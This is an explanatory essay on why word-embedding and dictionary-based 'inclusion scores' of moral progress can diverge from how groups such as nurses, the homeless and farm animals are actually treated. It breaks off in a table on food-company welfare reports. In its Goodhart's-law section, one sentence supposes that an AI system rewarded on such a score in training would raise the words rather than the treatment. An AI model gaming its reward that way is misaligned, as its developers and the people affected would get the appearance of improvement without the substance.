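# Inclusive moral language and actual treatment: why text-based measures of moral progress can mislead

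## What it means to measure moral progress by words

Moral progress is change for the better in how people regard and treat one another and other living things. Researchers can't survey people from the past about whom they cared for, so some psychologists and economists look for moral progress in text. They search large collections of books for the words for a group, measure how often those words appear or which words appear near them, and calculate an inclusion score, a number that stands for how much moral concern a society expresses for that group. They take a rising score as evidence that the society has become more caring. The score provides little direct evidence of treatment, meaning how people house, hire, pay, imprison or kill members of the group.

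Public praise for British nurses early in the Covid-19 pandemic did not bring them a pay rise that matched expected inflation. In the spring of 2020, people across the United Kingdom stood at their doors once a week and clapped for health workers. People had called medical staff heroes before the pandemic, but the habit spread. *Marking time in lockdown*, a study of how the country made heroes in those months, lists a television documentary, a campaign for a medal and a new brand of lager as examples. In January 2021 Donna Kinnair, head of the Royal College of Nursing, wrote that her members wanted "proper recognition and fair pay - not more clapping". Ministers proposed a 1% rise that March and, after widespread criticism, later settled on 3%. The Treasury expected inflation of 3.7%, so the college estimated that an experienced nurse would lose more than £200 in real terms, as *Stylist*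 reported in *Why nurses are "angry and upset"*.

Public sympathy may have helped raise the offer from 1% to 3%, but the offer still did not exceed inflation. Nurses' pay rose about 2% more than inflation in 2020, according to the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, but a 2018 deal covered that year, and average pay was still around 5% lower in real terms than a decade before. Some staff distrusted the praise. In the survey behind *Clapping for carers in the Covid-19 crisis*, only 22 of the 815 people who added comments mentioned heroism, but most of those 22 rejected the label, which they saw as a way to prevent criticism of how the health service treated its workers.

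A program that counted warm words near "nurse" in British newspapers would very likely have shown great moral progress in 2020. The word–treatment gap is the difference between the concern a text expresses for a group and the way people treat that group. How far anyone can trust an inclusion score depends on how wide that gap tends to be, and on whether the score overstates or understates how well the group is treated.

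### The moral circle

Most text-based work on moral progress starts from the idea of a moral circle, the set of beings whose welfare a person or society takes to matter. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) places family and friends near the centre of this circle, and wrongdoers and invertebrate animals near the edge, where there is little or no concern. It reports that English books came to express more concern between the 1830s and the 1990s.

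The idea of an expanding moral circle goes back to the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky's *History of European Morals* (1869). Lecky held that benevolent feeling at first embraces only the family, then widens to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, until it affects even how people deal with animals. The philosopher Peter Singer took up the image in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) and added an explanation. As Musschenga and Meynen (2017) summarise it in *Moral Progress*, altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect kin and community, and developed into an ethic that people consciously choose.

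In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell argue that moral progress is more than the growth of the moral circle, though they regard growing inclusion as possibly the most important kind of progress. Sometimes a society improves by shrinking the circle. If people grant moral standing to sacred objects, and living beings suffer greatly as a result, then removing that standing is an advance. A stronger commitment to everyone can also weaken commitments to fellow members of a group more than it should. And many advances leave the circle the same size, as when people stop condemning interracial marriage or start condemning sexual harassment at work. Buchanan and Powell do allow that wrongly excluding a being will often do more harm than wrongly including one, which is some reason for a bias towards inclusion. Still, even an inclusion score that tracked concern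 perfectly would not measure moral progress as a whole.

Lecky had a different worry, which bears more directly on texts. He wrote in his preface that to judge the moral condition of an age, a historian must examine both the ideal of its moralists and how far ordinary people lived up to it. He thought the age of the highest moral teaching was often not the age of the best general practice. A corrupt society, in his view, sometimes produces indulgent moralists and sometimes provokes severe ones, so lofty writing might be a symptom of bad conduct. He also noticed that people can keep using a moral word while its meaning in practice changes. A Roman of Pliny's time and a Victorian Englishman would both have praised humanity as a virtue, but the Roman could also have keenly enjoyed the gladiatorial games.

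### Belief, expression, law and practice

Lecky's distinction between the ideal and its realisation needs a little more detail before it can help in judging a score. Take the idea that equality applies to women as well as men. People may come to believe it. They may say and write it, whether or not they believe it. A parliament may make it law, and employers may then pay women as they pay men. Someone could reasonably call any of these changes progress, and each can happen without the next.

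Philosophers differ over what to count as moral progress. In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) recognises two kinds. Progress in belief is a deeper grasp of moral concepts that people already have, and progress in practices is applying that deeper understanding in behaviour or social institutions. Ruth Macklin's 1977 test, quoted by Musschenga and Meynen, is more demanding. One society shows more moral progress than another if it is less tolerant of human suffering, or gives more recognition to human dignity, "as expressed in the laws, customs, institutions, and practices" of each. Because this test applies to laws and customs rather than writing, a society that wrote sympathetically about prisoners but continued to flog them would show no progress.

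Musschenga and Meynen divide morality into a moral code, the motives and emotions people act from, their actions and habits, and the institutions in which a society lays down its morality. They do not list speech separately. They assume that these parts depend on one another, so real progress would show up in all of them. *The dynamics of moral progress* similarly argues that changes in belief and institutions are intertwined and driven mainly by social and economic conditions. If that is right, words should carry some information about the rest of morality, but the two need not change at the same time or by the same amount.

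Buchanan and Powell also point out that treatment can improve for reasons unrelated to morality. In 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to free adult men throughout the territories Rome controlled. Some historians suspect that he wanted to quell unrest, raise more tax or enlarge the pool of recruits. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen roughly fiftyfold over five and a half centuries, and if Norbert Elias and Steven Pinker are right about the causes, the early part of that fall owed more to strong states and growing markets than to changes in people's moral attitudes. Buchanan and Powell hold that moral progress in the fullest sense must involve the exercise or improvement of people's moral capacities. They also accept a weaker sense that includes Caracalla's edict whatever his motives, but excludes improvements with no human motive behind them, such as an epidemic that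 dies out by itself. Lumer, in *Moral progress*, treats improvements in the state of the world, judged by moral criteria of social well-being, as a separate category alongside progress in moral theory and progress in moral systems and action.

What people count as moral progress depends on what they think morality is for. Someone who cares most about character will look for better motives, and may find Caracalla's edict morally uninteresting. Someone who cares most about welfare will see the edict as a large gain, and sincere sympathy that leads to no action as almost worthless. But hardly anyone values expression for its own sake, and people usually cite it as evidence of something else.

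### Kant's sign of progress

Immanuel Kant made the best-known argument for treating public expression as evidence of moral progress. Leach and colleagues cite him for the claim that shifts in how people express concern can be an important indicator of such progress.

In *The Contest of Faculties* (1798), Kant looked for an event in his own time that would prove a moral tendency in the human race. He found it in the reaction of people who watched the French Revolution from abroad. They openly sided with the revolutionaries, although they had nothing to gain and could get into serious trouble for saying so. Kant reasoned that because this sympathy was universal, it revealed something about mankind as a whole. Because it was also disinterested, he thought only a moral disposition could have caused it. He concluded that human beings have a moral character, "or at least the makings of one", and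 that this gave grounds to hope for improvement and was already a form of improvement in itself.

Kant took care to separate this conclusion from the fate of the Revolution. He wrote that the Revolution might succeed or fail, and that it might be so full of misery and atrocities that no right-thinking person would choose to repeat it. The onlookers had no intention of joining in. Kant held elsewhere that overthrowing a sovereign always violates moral duty, as Burdman notes in *Between Enthusiasm and Sublimity*, so he could hardly have based his conclusion on the revolutionary act.

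The argument supports inclusion scores less well than it seems to. It concerns character, and Kant says outright that the sign would stand even if the events were a catastrophe for the people living through them. The onlookers' words were also good evidence because they were dangerous to utter, while most sentences in a modern corpus of books carry no risk for their authors, and some earn them credit. The claim to universality is also doubtful, since the people who publish books are a small and unusual part of any population.

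Kant also knew that fear can produce the language of rights as readily as conviction can. Later in the same passage he asks why no ruler has ever dared to say openly that the people have no rights against him. He answers that saying so would rouse all the ruler's subjects against him, however well fed and protected they were. A count of royal proclamations that respected the people's rights would therefore measure, at least in part, what rulers were afraid to say.

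### Proxies, criteria and Goodhart's law

An inclusion score is a proxy that researchers use because it is easier to measure than what they care about. Musschenga and Meynen point out that a test such as "has the scope of moral concern widened?" is easy to apply, whereas it is almost impossible to tell in practice whether people's motives have become purer, since motives are often unclear even to those who have them. They also describe the philosopher Jeremy Evans's proposal that philosophers who disagree about what moral progress is could still agree on a "proxy property" that reliably tracks it, without claiming that the two are the same. His candidate is the measured welfare of populations, which is much closer to treatment than to words.

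A proxy has to change when the thing it measures changes and hold still when it doesn't, as the mercury in a thermometer does with temperature. It also helps to know why the two are connected. For inclusion scores, the connection is mostly assumed. In *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, the economist Jetter (2024) openly assumes that the language of books reflects, to a non-trivial extent, the actions, attitudes, beliefs and culture of its time. In support, he cites research in which language predicts such things as saving, cheating and voting. That research suggests that words carry information about the people who use them, but it leaves open whether, over two centuries, they also carry information about what happens to the people they describe.

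Leach and colleagues checked that their score was higher for family members than for outsiders, as moral concern is when researchers ask people about it directly. This check is sensible, but it compares words with stated attitudes, not with treatment. It also tests only how the score ranks groups. A score can rank groups correctly in every decade and still mislead about change between decades, and Leach and colleagues concede that the match between such measures and self-reported beliefs over time "is not strong". Jetter, who used a dictionary count (a tally of words from a fixed list), found that universalist moral language declined in six languages between 1800 and 2000, while Leach and colleagues found concern growing for most of that period. Either one of the two measures is a poor guide to the moral circle or they measure different things.

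So far the score has only been used to observe. It may have flaws, but the writers whose work it scored, such as novelists of the 1850s, were not trying to manipulate it. Once the score becomes a criterion, a measure used to decide things such as which reforms a foundation supports, which companies win a contract or how developers reward an AI system in training, people who stand to gain from a higher score have a reason to raise it, and changing words is usually easier than changing treatment.

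Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people or machines optimize for it. For example, a call centre manager might notice that her best staff close the most calls per hour and start paying bonuses based on that number. The quickest way to close a call is to get the customer off the line, so within a few weeks staff are closing more calls but solving fewer customers' problems, even though the manager was right that her best staff had closed the most calls.

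The law also affects Kant's argument, which required the onlookers to be disinterested. Rewarding sympathetic language gives them an interest in using it, so a criterion based on that language undermines its own evidence. An inclusion score could therefore be a fair guide to the nineteenth century but a bad basis for allocating money today.

### Four combinations of words and treatment

Goodhart's law might suggest that the only danger is flattery, with words running ahead of conduct. Errors in the other direction are possible too.

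| | Treatment improves | Treatment does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Expressed concern grows** | Both improve, and the score is right | Only words improve, and the score is too high |
| **Expressed concern does not grow** | Only treatment improves, and the score is too low | Neither improves, and the score is right |

The British campaign against the slave trade belongs in the top left. After Parliament rejected an abolition bill in 1791, campaigners linked the sugar on English tables to the suffering of slaves across the Atlantic, and at least 300,000 people joined a boycott, according to Dale Jamieson, as summarised by Musschenga and Meynen. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. Even here the words came well before the change in treatment, so a researcher who looked only at the 1790s would have seen a gap between them. The nurses' pay award after the applause of 2020 goes in the top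 right.

The bottom left is easy to forget. If Elias and Pinker are right, Europeans could have become far less likely to die by violence in centuries when their books expressed no more concern for strangers than before. An inclusion score would then not have shown one of the largest improvements on record. Caracalla's edict may also belong in the bottom left for the free men who gained citizenship, though it belongs in the bottom right for the slaves it left out.

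How a case is classified can also depend on the years a researcher picks. Attention to the words for marginalised people has grown over the past three decades. *Terms That Refer to Homeless Populations* surveyed a convenience sample of American service providers, researchers and policy makers, and found that "person experiencing homelessness" was the most common term among them. Meanwhile, homelessness in the United States climbed to record highs and stayed there for years. Then it had its largest drop in over a decade, to nearly 700,000 people, as Ludden (2026) reported in *Homelessness in the U.S. saw its largest drop*. A study that ended at the peak would have found better words and worse treatment, while one that measured only the final year could have found both improving. The Trump administration and advocacy groups give different reasons for the drop, and the timing alone cannot show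 that vocabulary contributed to it.

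## How an inclusion score is computed from text

Leach and colleagues studied much the same books as Jetter and drew the opposite conclusions, but they computed their scores differently. Jetter simply counted words. Leach and colleagues used a technique called word embedding to measure how strongly words for particular beings, such as "pig" or "foreigner", are associated with words of concern.

### Word embeddings and cosine similarity

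A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. A program starts by giving every word random numbers. It then goes through a collection of texts a few words at a time, adjusting the numbers so that each word's vector gets better at predicting the words around it. By the end, words that appear in similar surroundings have similar vectors. Leach and colleagues give the example of "fork", whose vector should be similar to that of "knife" and unlike that of "sky".

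A vector can also be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To calculate it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Real vectors usually have a few hundred numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "pig" is (3, 4), "help" is (4, 3) and "apathy" is (4, −3). Each vector has length 5, so the similarity of "pig" and "help" is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the similarity of "pig" and "apathy" is (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0. In this invented example, people use the word "pig" in much the same contexts as the word "help".

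To follow a word through history, researchers need a separate embedding for each period. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) presents a method for building these and tests it against known changes in meaning. Their HistWords project released one model per decade for several collections of books. The project also rotates each decade's arrows to line up with those of other decades. Rotation doesn't change the angles between arrows from the same decade, so it doesn't affect a score that compares words only within a single decade.

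### How Leach and colleagues scored 84 words

Leach and colleagues used the HistWords models for English-language Google Books, a collection of about eight million books. They chose 84 words for people, animals and parts of nature, 14 in each of six categories. The table lists some of the words and each category's average score over the whole period.

| Category | Some of the words | Average score |
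|---|---|---|
| Family | husband, niece, grandmother | 1.48 |
| Ingroup | ally, colleague, neighbour | 0.80 |
| Animals | dog, pig, shark | 0.62 |
| Marginalized people | unemployed, Jew, woman, pauper | 0.29 |
| Environment | river, forest, planet | 0.26 |
| Outgroup | foreigner, intruder, rival | −0.49 |

They also needed words for concern and indifference. The concern list has 18 words, all forms of "care", "concern", "compassion", "help" and "sympathy". The 11 words on the indifference list are "apathy", "unconcerned" and forms of "disregard", "indifference" and "neglect". They added "neglect" when they expanded their starting lists with WordNet, a database of related words. They then dropped any word that was missing from one of the historical models.

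To score "pig" in the 1850s, they took its cosine similarity to each concern word and averaged the results. They did the same with the indifference words and subtracted the second average from the first. Finally, they scaled the difference by the spread of such differences within that decade's model:

score = (mean similarity to concern words − mean similarity to indifference words) / standard deviation

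This is a version of the word embedding association test. Other researchers had used the test to show, for example, that European American names are more closely associated with pleasant words in English text than African American names are.

Leach and colleagues repeated the calculation for every word in every decade from the 1830s to the 1990s and found an overall upward trend of β = .12 (95% confidence interval .05 to .18). If β is a standardized slope, as it usually is, the rise over the whole period is roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation. The gap between family and outgroup words is about 2 standard deviations. Leach and colleagues call the upward trends "quite modest" and note that the differences between groups typically overshadow them.

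Scores for marginalized people rose more steeply than scores for family and ingroup words, with a difference in slope of .25 (interval .02 to .47). By the end of the period, words for marginalized people scored about the same as ingroup words. Excluding the words for marginalized people lowers the overall slope from .12 to .08. A more general test found no sign that low-scoring words gained more than high-scoring ones, so it isn't clear that concern spread outward from the centre of the circle, as Lecky and Singer described. Writing about concern for nearly everyone, including husbands and nieces, may simply have become more common.

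The trend remained when Leach and colleagues controlled for how positive the language around each word was and for how often books mentioned the word. They also found it in fiction and in a smaller collection of American texts with a fixed balance of genres. But these last two checks were narrower, because the models lacked many of the words. Only three of the 14 words for marginalized people were left ("native", "Jew" and "woman"), and the words listed for the comparison include seven of concern but none of indifference.

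Animals, a category that includes sharks and snakes, score higher on average than marginalized people, a category that includes the elderly and the disabled. This is unlikely to mean that English-speaking society cared more about animals like sharks. One possible explanation is that reformers wrote a great deal about the neglect of paupers, while hardly anyone described sharks as neglected.

### A worked example: the pig

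Suppose each list had only three words and the standard deviation was always 0.10. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | care | help | sympathy | neglect | disregard | apathy | Difference of means | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | .20 | .15 | .10 | .12 | .08 | .04 | .15 − .08 = .07 | 0.7 |
| After exposés of neglected pigs | .20 | .15 | .10 | .30 | .08 | .04 | .15 − .14 = .01 | 0.1 |
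| After advertisements about pig care | .38 | .15 | .10 | .12 | .08 | .04 | .21 − .08 = .13 | 1.3 |

In the second row, journalists have published a series of books about farmers who leave sick pigs to die. They are plainly concerned about pigs, but they use the word "neglect" so often that "pig" moves towards it, and the score drops. In the third row, pork producers have repeatedly promised in magazines that they care for their pigs. The score nearly doubles, whether or not the promises are true.

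A real exposé would probably also contain words like "help" and "sympathy", so it could raise or lower the score. But the actual lists make the problem slightly worse than the toy example suggests, because forms of "neglect" make up four of the 11 indifference words, while forms of "care" make up only four of the 18 concern words. If "pig" moved 0.1 closer to every form of "neglect", the difference of means would fall by .036, whereas the same move toward every form of "care" would raise it by only .022. Many words common in protest, such as "cruelty" and "suffering", are on neither list.

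### Counting moral words instead

Jetter used a dictionary count, which needs no embeddings. His word lists come from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a vocabulary that psychologists developed to detect different kinds of moral concern in text. He treated words about care, harm and fairness as universal, since they can apply to anyone, and words about loyalty and authority as communal, since they concern particular groups or relationships. For each language and year, he calculated:

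net universalism = % of words that are universal − % of words that are communal

He applied this to about 15 million books in American English, British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian, with the help of professional translators. Between the first decade of the 19th century and the last decade of the 20th, net universalism fell by two to three standard deviations. The fall was small in absolute terms, because the series varies very little. In American English, the universal share fell from 0.39% to 0.33% of all words and the communal share rose from 0.65% to 0.72%, a net change of about 13 words in every 10,000. In every language except Spanish and German, the measure rose again in the second half of the 20th century, but not to its earlier level. In the version of the study that Jetter published in 2026, the long decline also appears in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew books.

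Many of the words don't fit their labels. The most common "universal" word in English is "war", which accounts for about a tenth of all universal language in American books. "Kill", "attack" and "wound" are also on the universal list. The communal list includes "family", "community", "solidarity" and "immigrant", but also "group", "class", "control" and "position", which can appear in text that has nothing to do with morality, such as a chemistry textbook. "Segregate" is on both lists, so it has no net effect on the score. A pamphlet urging solidarity with immigrant families would therefore lower net universalism, while a battlefield report would raise it.

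Jetter tested whether a few common words accounted for the decline by leaving out the three most frequent universal entries, and the measure still fell in all six languages. But his comparison texts suggest that the count mostly reflects genre. Universal words make up 0.26% of the New Testament and 1.03% of Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration speech, yet few readers would conclude that the speech expresses four times as much concern for all humanity.

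The same dictionary shows more complicated trends when researchers keep its categories separate. In *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) tracked 304 moral terms in English-language Google Books from 1900 to 2007. They set each term's peak frequency to 100 before averaging the terms in each category, so that a common word like "war" would not dominate the average. Use of words about harm and care declined gradually until about 1960, except for increases around the two world wars, and rose steeply from about 1980. Use of words about group loyalty rose throughout the century, while use of words about authority peaked in the late 1960s and then fell.

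Wheeler and colleagues also found that the fairness words did not follow a common trend. They split each category's words at random into two halves and checked whether the halves rose and fell together. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the other categories scored at least .90, but fairness scored −.82, meaning that when one half became more common, the other tended to become rarer. They concluded that trends in the fairness category were risky to interpret. Their word list differs somewhat from Jetter's and their study covers a shorter period, but fairness words make up 45 of the 96 entries in his universal vocabulary, so the decline he found may not describe a change in any single thing.

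### Why the two methods disagree

Scientific writing in Google Books may distort the size of both trends, but it probably doesn't explain why Leach and colleagues found a rise and Jetter found a fall. In *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) showed that scientific and medical writing had come to dominate the collection, and argued that this undermines most earlier claims about culture drawn from it. More scientific writing would make moral words a smaller share of the text even if novelists and clergymen wrote exactly as before. According to Pechenick and colleagues, only the second version of the English Fiction collection escaped heavy influence from professional texts. However, Leach and colleagues also found their rise in fiction, and Jetter also found his fall there.

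Leach and colleagues reran their analysis with care words from moral foundations research, which Jetter's dictionary also comes from, and reported broadly the same result. The choice of moral words therefore probably isn't the whole explanation either.

The main difference between the methods is what they measure. Jetter's count depends on how much of all writing uses moral words, while the embedding score depends on how people write about particular beings when they mention them. If books devoted fewer pages to war and justice and more to engineering, the universal share would fall, but "pig" could still move closer to "care" in the remaining passages about pigs, and both results would be correct.

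The methods also treat language about family and friends in opposite ways. When writers describe nieces and neighbours more tenderly, the overall embedding score rises. Jetter subtracts communal language, so a novel full of families and communities lowers his measure. Subtracting makes sense if people divide a fixed amount of moral concern between insiders and outsiders, but it hides growth in concern if people can come to care more about both.

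The embedding score is the better of the two for judging the size of the moral circle, because it refers to particular beings. A count of "war", "justice" and "benefit" doesn't show who is at war, who receives justice or who benefits. But the embedding score also shows only a small change, and it has limitations besides its handling of the word "neglect".

### What the embedding score leaves out

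An association between two words does not show who cares for whom, because "the woman cared for the child" and "the child cared for the woman" put the same words close together. Women have done much of the world's nursing and child-rearing, so "woman" could move closer to "care" because books describe women caring for others, even if no one cares more about women. The same may be true of "mother" and "wife", which belong to the highest-scoring category.

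Negation causes a similar problem. "Nobody helped the beggar" puts "beggar" near "helped", a word from the concern list. The public data make such cases harder to catch because, as Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Google Books provides fragments of up to five words instead of complete sentences. A fragment containing "beggar" therefore leaves out a denial or sarcastic aside six words away.

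Many of the words also have more than one meaning, but the model gives each spelling a single vector. "Bear" is on the list of animals, but it is also a verb, as in "bear witness". "Concerning" is on the list of concern words, but in older books it very often means "about", as in a treatise concerning rivers. Ash, Stammbach and Tobia (2023), in *What is (and was) a person?*, found this problem in a related score, which measures whether texts describe something as able to act and to feel. Nouns that double as verbs, such as "fish" and "drop", appeared misleadingly active. The score agreed better with human judgment once they removed those nouns.

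Meanings also change over time. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) used decade-by-decade embeddings from the same HistWords project to classify words by moral category. They found that "help" was closest to the vocabulary of sanctity in the early 19th century and switched to the vocabulary of care around 1880. Forms of "help" make up four of the 18 concern words, so part of Leach and colleagues' measure changed meaning during the period they studied. Hamilton and colleagues found that, after controlling for frequency, words with several meanings change faster than words with few. "Care", "help" and "concern" all have several meanings, so there is reason to expect more such changes.

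Xie and colleagues also found that "Jew" was among the ten words that moved fastest towards moral relevance between 1800 and 2000, and that the moral category it came closest to was degradation. A growing amount of moral writing about a group can consist largely of insults, or of other people quoting and condemning those insults. Leach and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem because they measure closeness to concern, not to moral language as a whole.

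None of these methods checks whether a statement is true. If a prison governor writes that his staff treat inmates with compassion, the sentence counts the same as a visitor's honest account. The inmates' view may not count if nobody published it.

### Who wrote the books

Most people in the past left no books behind. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a study in which people talked to a language model limited to historical texts, notes that people were not equally able to write, publish and preserve texts. It says that surviving collections "over-represent literate and institutionally connected groups", and that later steps such as archiving and scanning can add to the bias. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models can answer as writers from a given period, similarly describes the written record as a biased sample of past behaviour. An inclusion score for "pauper" in the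 1840s therefore mostly reflects how other people wrote about paupers.

The mix of authors also changes. Ash and colleagues found that American texts came to describe men and women as equally able to act, and suggested that one reason might be an increase in female writers in recent decades. They couldn't test this because their collection has no information about authors. The same could happen with any group. If disabled people begin to publish books about their own lives, the score for "disabled" may rise without any change in what other people think of them. That would be a kind of progress, but the score is supposed to measure other people's attitudes.

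Google Books is also a poor guide to what people read. Pechenick and colleagues note that it includes one copy of each book, so a bestseller gets no more weight than a book hardly anyone read. Wheeler and colleagues cite research suggesting that events can take up to ten years to affect literature, which would make it hard to tell whether a change in words came before or after a change in treatment.

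### Newer methods

More recent work tries to account for context and to compare scores with something outside the text. Ash and colleagues had already made such a comparison. They asked more than 3,000 people to rate how far different entities can act and feel, and compared the ratings with their embedding scores. For the capacity to feel, the two rankings correlated at .83 on a short list of 31 entities, but only .36 on the full list of 255. An embedding score can evidently match human ratings well on a short list of clear cases and much less well on a wider one. *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (2026) argues that research of this kind needs models adapted to the language and period, and validation against expert judgment or external historical evidence.

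Ramezani and colleagues built their own system, HistMoral, by combining historical texts with data on which words people think of when they see another word. It uses a language model called BERT to represent words in context, and a second neural network to estimate how strongly people would have associated a concept with morality. They wanted to distinguish moral association from words simply appearing near each other. "Cigarettes", for example, might often appear near "law" and "regulation" before many people think smoking is wrong. Across 117 categories of concepts, HistMoral's estimates correlated at .74 with present-day human associations, compared with .57 for the general-purpose model GPT-4o.

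That is an improvement, but HistMoral estimates how moralized a concept is, not how much people care about it. Diseases, for example, score very high. Its human data also date from 2011 to 2018, so the comparison can't show directly that the estimates for the 1850s are right. Ramezani and colleagues looked for indirect support in known history and found that in wartime, countries and other parties to a conflict became more moralized, and in more negative terms.

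Other researchers classify whole passages. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), people labelled short passages in several languages according to whether the writer was using moral values to make a point. One passage mentions child poverty but only describes a research project on it, so it doesn't count as moralizing. A dictionary count would give it the same score as an appeal on behalf of poor children if both used the same words.

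Van Dalfsen (2025), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Animals in Early Modern Dutch Literature*, used a large language model for this kind of reading. He divided about 1,300 Dutch texts from 1600 to 1800 into 1.15 million short passages and trained one model to find those that mention animals. A version of Google's Gemini then sorted these passages by the attitude they express. A verse that tells sailors not to strike gulls counts as moral concern, while a passage about the usefulness of wool counts as exploitation. This avoids the problem with "neglect", because the classification depends on what a passage means, not on whether a listed word appears nearby.

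Van Dalfsen found no significant change in ethical concern for animals, although historians had argued that it grew in this period. Among passages that expressed some attitude towards animals, the shares about exploiting and studying them rose, while symbolic uses such as comparing a man to a lion declined. The model's overall accuracy score was 0.79 out of 1 on 143 test passages, but moral concern was so rare that he couldn't reliably estimate how often the model missed it. His collection also consists mainly of works that later generations considered culturally important, and he suspects that everyday texts would have contained more about using animals.

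## Farm animals: more words of concern, more animals in intensive farms

English books express more concern for animals than they did in the 1830s, but people now kill more animals for food than ever before. Because farm animals don't write books, a rising score for them can't come from members of the group becoming authors, a complication that affects scores for women or disabled people.

The historical series by Leach and colleagues provides little evidence about farm animals on its own. It ends in the 1990s, and its animal category pools chickens, cows, pigs and fish with dogs and lions. If writers grew fonder of dogs and felt no differently about chickens, the category's average would still rise.

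### How people write and talk about farm animals

In *Speciesism in everyday language*, Leach, Kitchin and colleagues (2022) gave farm animals their own word list. They used seven embedding models, built from sources such as news, Wikipedia, tweets, film scripts, conversations and older books, and calculated a score much like the historical one. Words for pets, such as "dog" and "kitten", were 0.42 standard deviations closer to words of concern (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.80) than words for food animals, such as "pig" and "chicken". Pets scored about as high as humans. The gap between pets and food animals fits how people treat them.

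The score fits less well for wild animals. Food animals scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on concern (interval 0.04 to 0.67) than a group of appealing wild animals that included dolphins and chimpanzees, even though English speakers do not raise dolphins or chimpanzees for slaughter. This may be because farming involves a lot of practical care. A manual on rearing calves will often use "care" and "help", whereas wild dolphins do not need looking after. When the researchers instead used words of value, such as "precious" and "worthless", the wild animals scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

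The word lists also miss much of the writing about farm animals. People usually write "pork" or "bacon" for a pig they are going to eat, and neither word is on the list of food animals. The choice of word may also affect readers. *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption* (May and Kumar, 2022) describes experiments in which euphemisms such as "beef" and "pork" reduced people's empathy for the animals. But Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal welfare at the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that euphemism can't fully explain bad treatment. People farm, poison and experiment on rabbits and mice by the hundreds of millions, even though "rabbit meat" and "mouse trap" name the animals directly and Bugs Bunny and Mickey Mouse are beloved characters.

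Lawmakers have also adopted the language of concern. Since 2009, Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has described animals as sentient beings. It requires the Union and its member states to pay full regard to animals' welfare in policy on farming and several other subjects, while respecting religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 created a committee to report on whether ministers have given animals' welfare due regard, and ministers must respond in Parliament. Neither law bans any farming practice. Laws against cruelty have more force, and cruelty to animals can be a felony in every American state. But Bollard notes that such laws typically exempt farm animals.

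Surveys also find a lot of concern. In a survey of 14 countries that Bollard cites, more than 75% of people agreed that farm animal welfare was important to them, about the same share as for pets. In a 2022 British survey, only 2% to 13% considered common factory farming practices acceptable. May and Kumar cite an American survey in which roughly 60% to 70% of people reported some discomfort with how the food industry uses animals, and agreed that factory farming was one of the most important social issues in the world. Only about 5% of Americans call themselves vegetarian. Because these are single surveys, they are evidence that concern is widespread, but not that it is growing. Agreeing with such a statement also requires no sacrifice, and many people who agreed would probably not have named factory farming if asked an open question about important social issues.

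### Slaughter counts and intensive farms

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, nearly 11 for every person alive, according to UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) data in Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* reports that the total has risen continuously for 60 years. The great majority are chickens. Ducks come second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

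A slaughter count is also a proxy for treatment, although a much closer one than a count of words. It leaves out the male chicks that egg hatcheries kill soon after they hatch because they will never lay eggs, and Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* notes that it also omits animals that die of disease or in accidents before slaughter. The count can also fall for reasons unrelated to kindness. The number of pigs slaughtered worldwide dipped in 2019 and 2020, probably because swine fever spread through Asia and farmers culled their herds.

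Fish are harder to count because the FAO records them by weight. Researchers have to convert tonnes into individual fish, and their estimates vary widely. Our World in Data gives a midpoint of 77 billion farmed fish killed each year, about the same as the number of chickens, but mentions another estimate almost twice as high. Farmed fish overtook wild-caught fish by weight in 2013, according to Faunalytics, and production has climbed steeply on every continent for decades.

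No government or international body regularly records how many of these animals live in factory farms. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, estimates that 74% of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish do, but warns that the figure for land animals relies heavily on an older source whose method is unclear. The estimate for the United States has a firmer basis. Researchers at the institute compared the number of animals per farm in the agricultural census with the size at which the Environmental Protection Agency classes a farm as a concentrated feeding operation. They concluded that 99% of American livestock, just over 10 billion animals, lived in factory farms in 2022, as Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* explains. Because this method depends mainly on size, a very large barn without cages would also count as a factory farm.

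There is no comparable estimate for 1961, so we don't know exactly how the intensive share has changed. But if the 74% estimate is anywhere near right, the number of land animals in intensive farms must have grown. Even if every farmed land animal had been in an intensive farm in 1961, growth of more than about a third in the total would be enough to make the number in intensive farms higher today, and the total has grown by far more than that.

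### What food companies promise and what they report

Companies publish their promises about animals and some information on whether they keep them, so the two can be compared directly. *The Business Benchmark on Farm Animal Welfare 2025 Report*, by Romanowicz, Amos and colleagues, assessed 149 of the world's largest food companies, including McDonald's, Nestlé and Walmart. It scored each company on 51 criteria in five groups, which carry different weights in the overall score. The averages below are the lowest and highest for the years 2022 to 2025.

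| Group of criteria | Weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|
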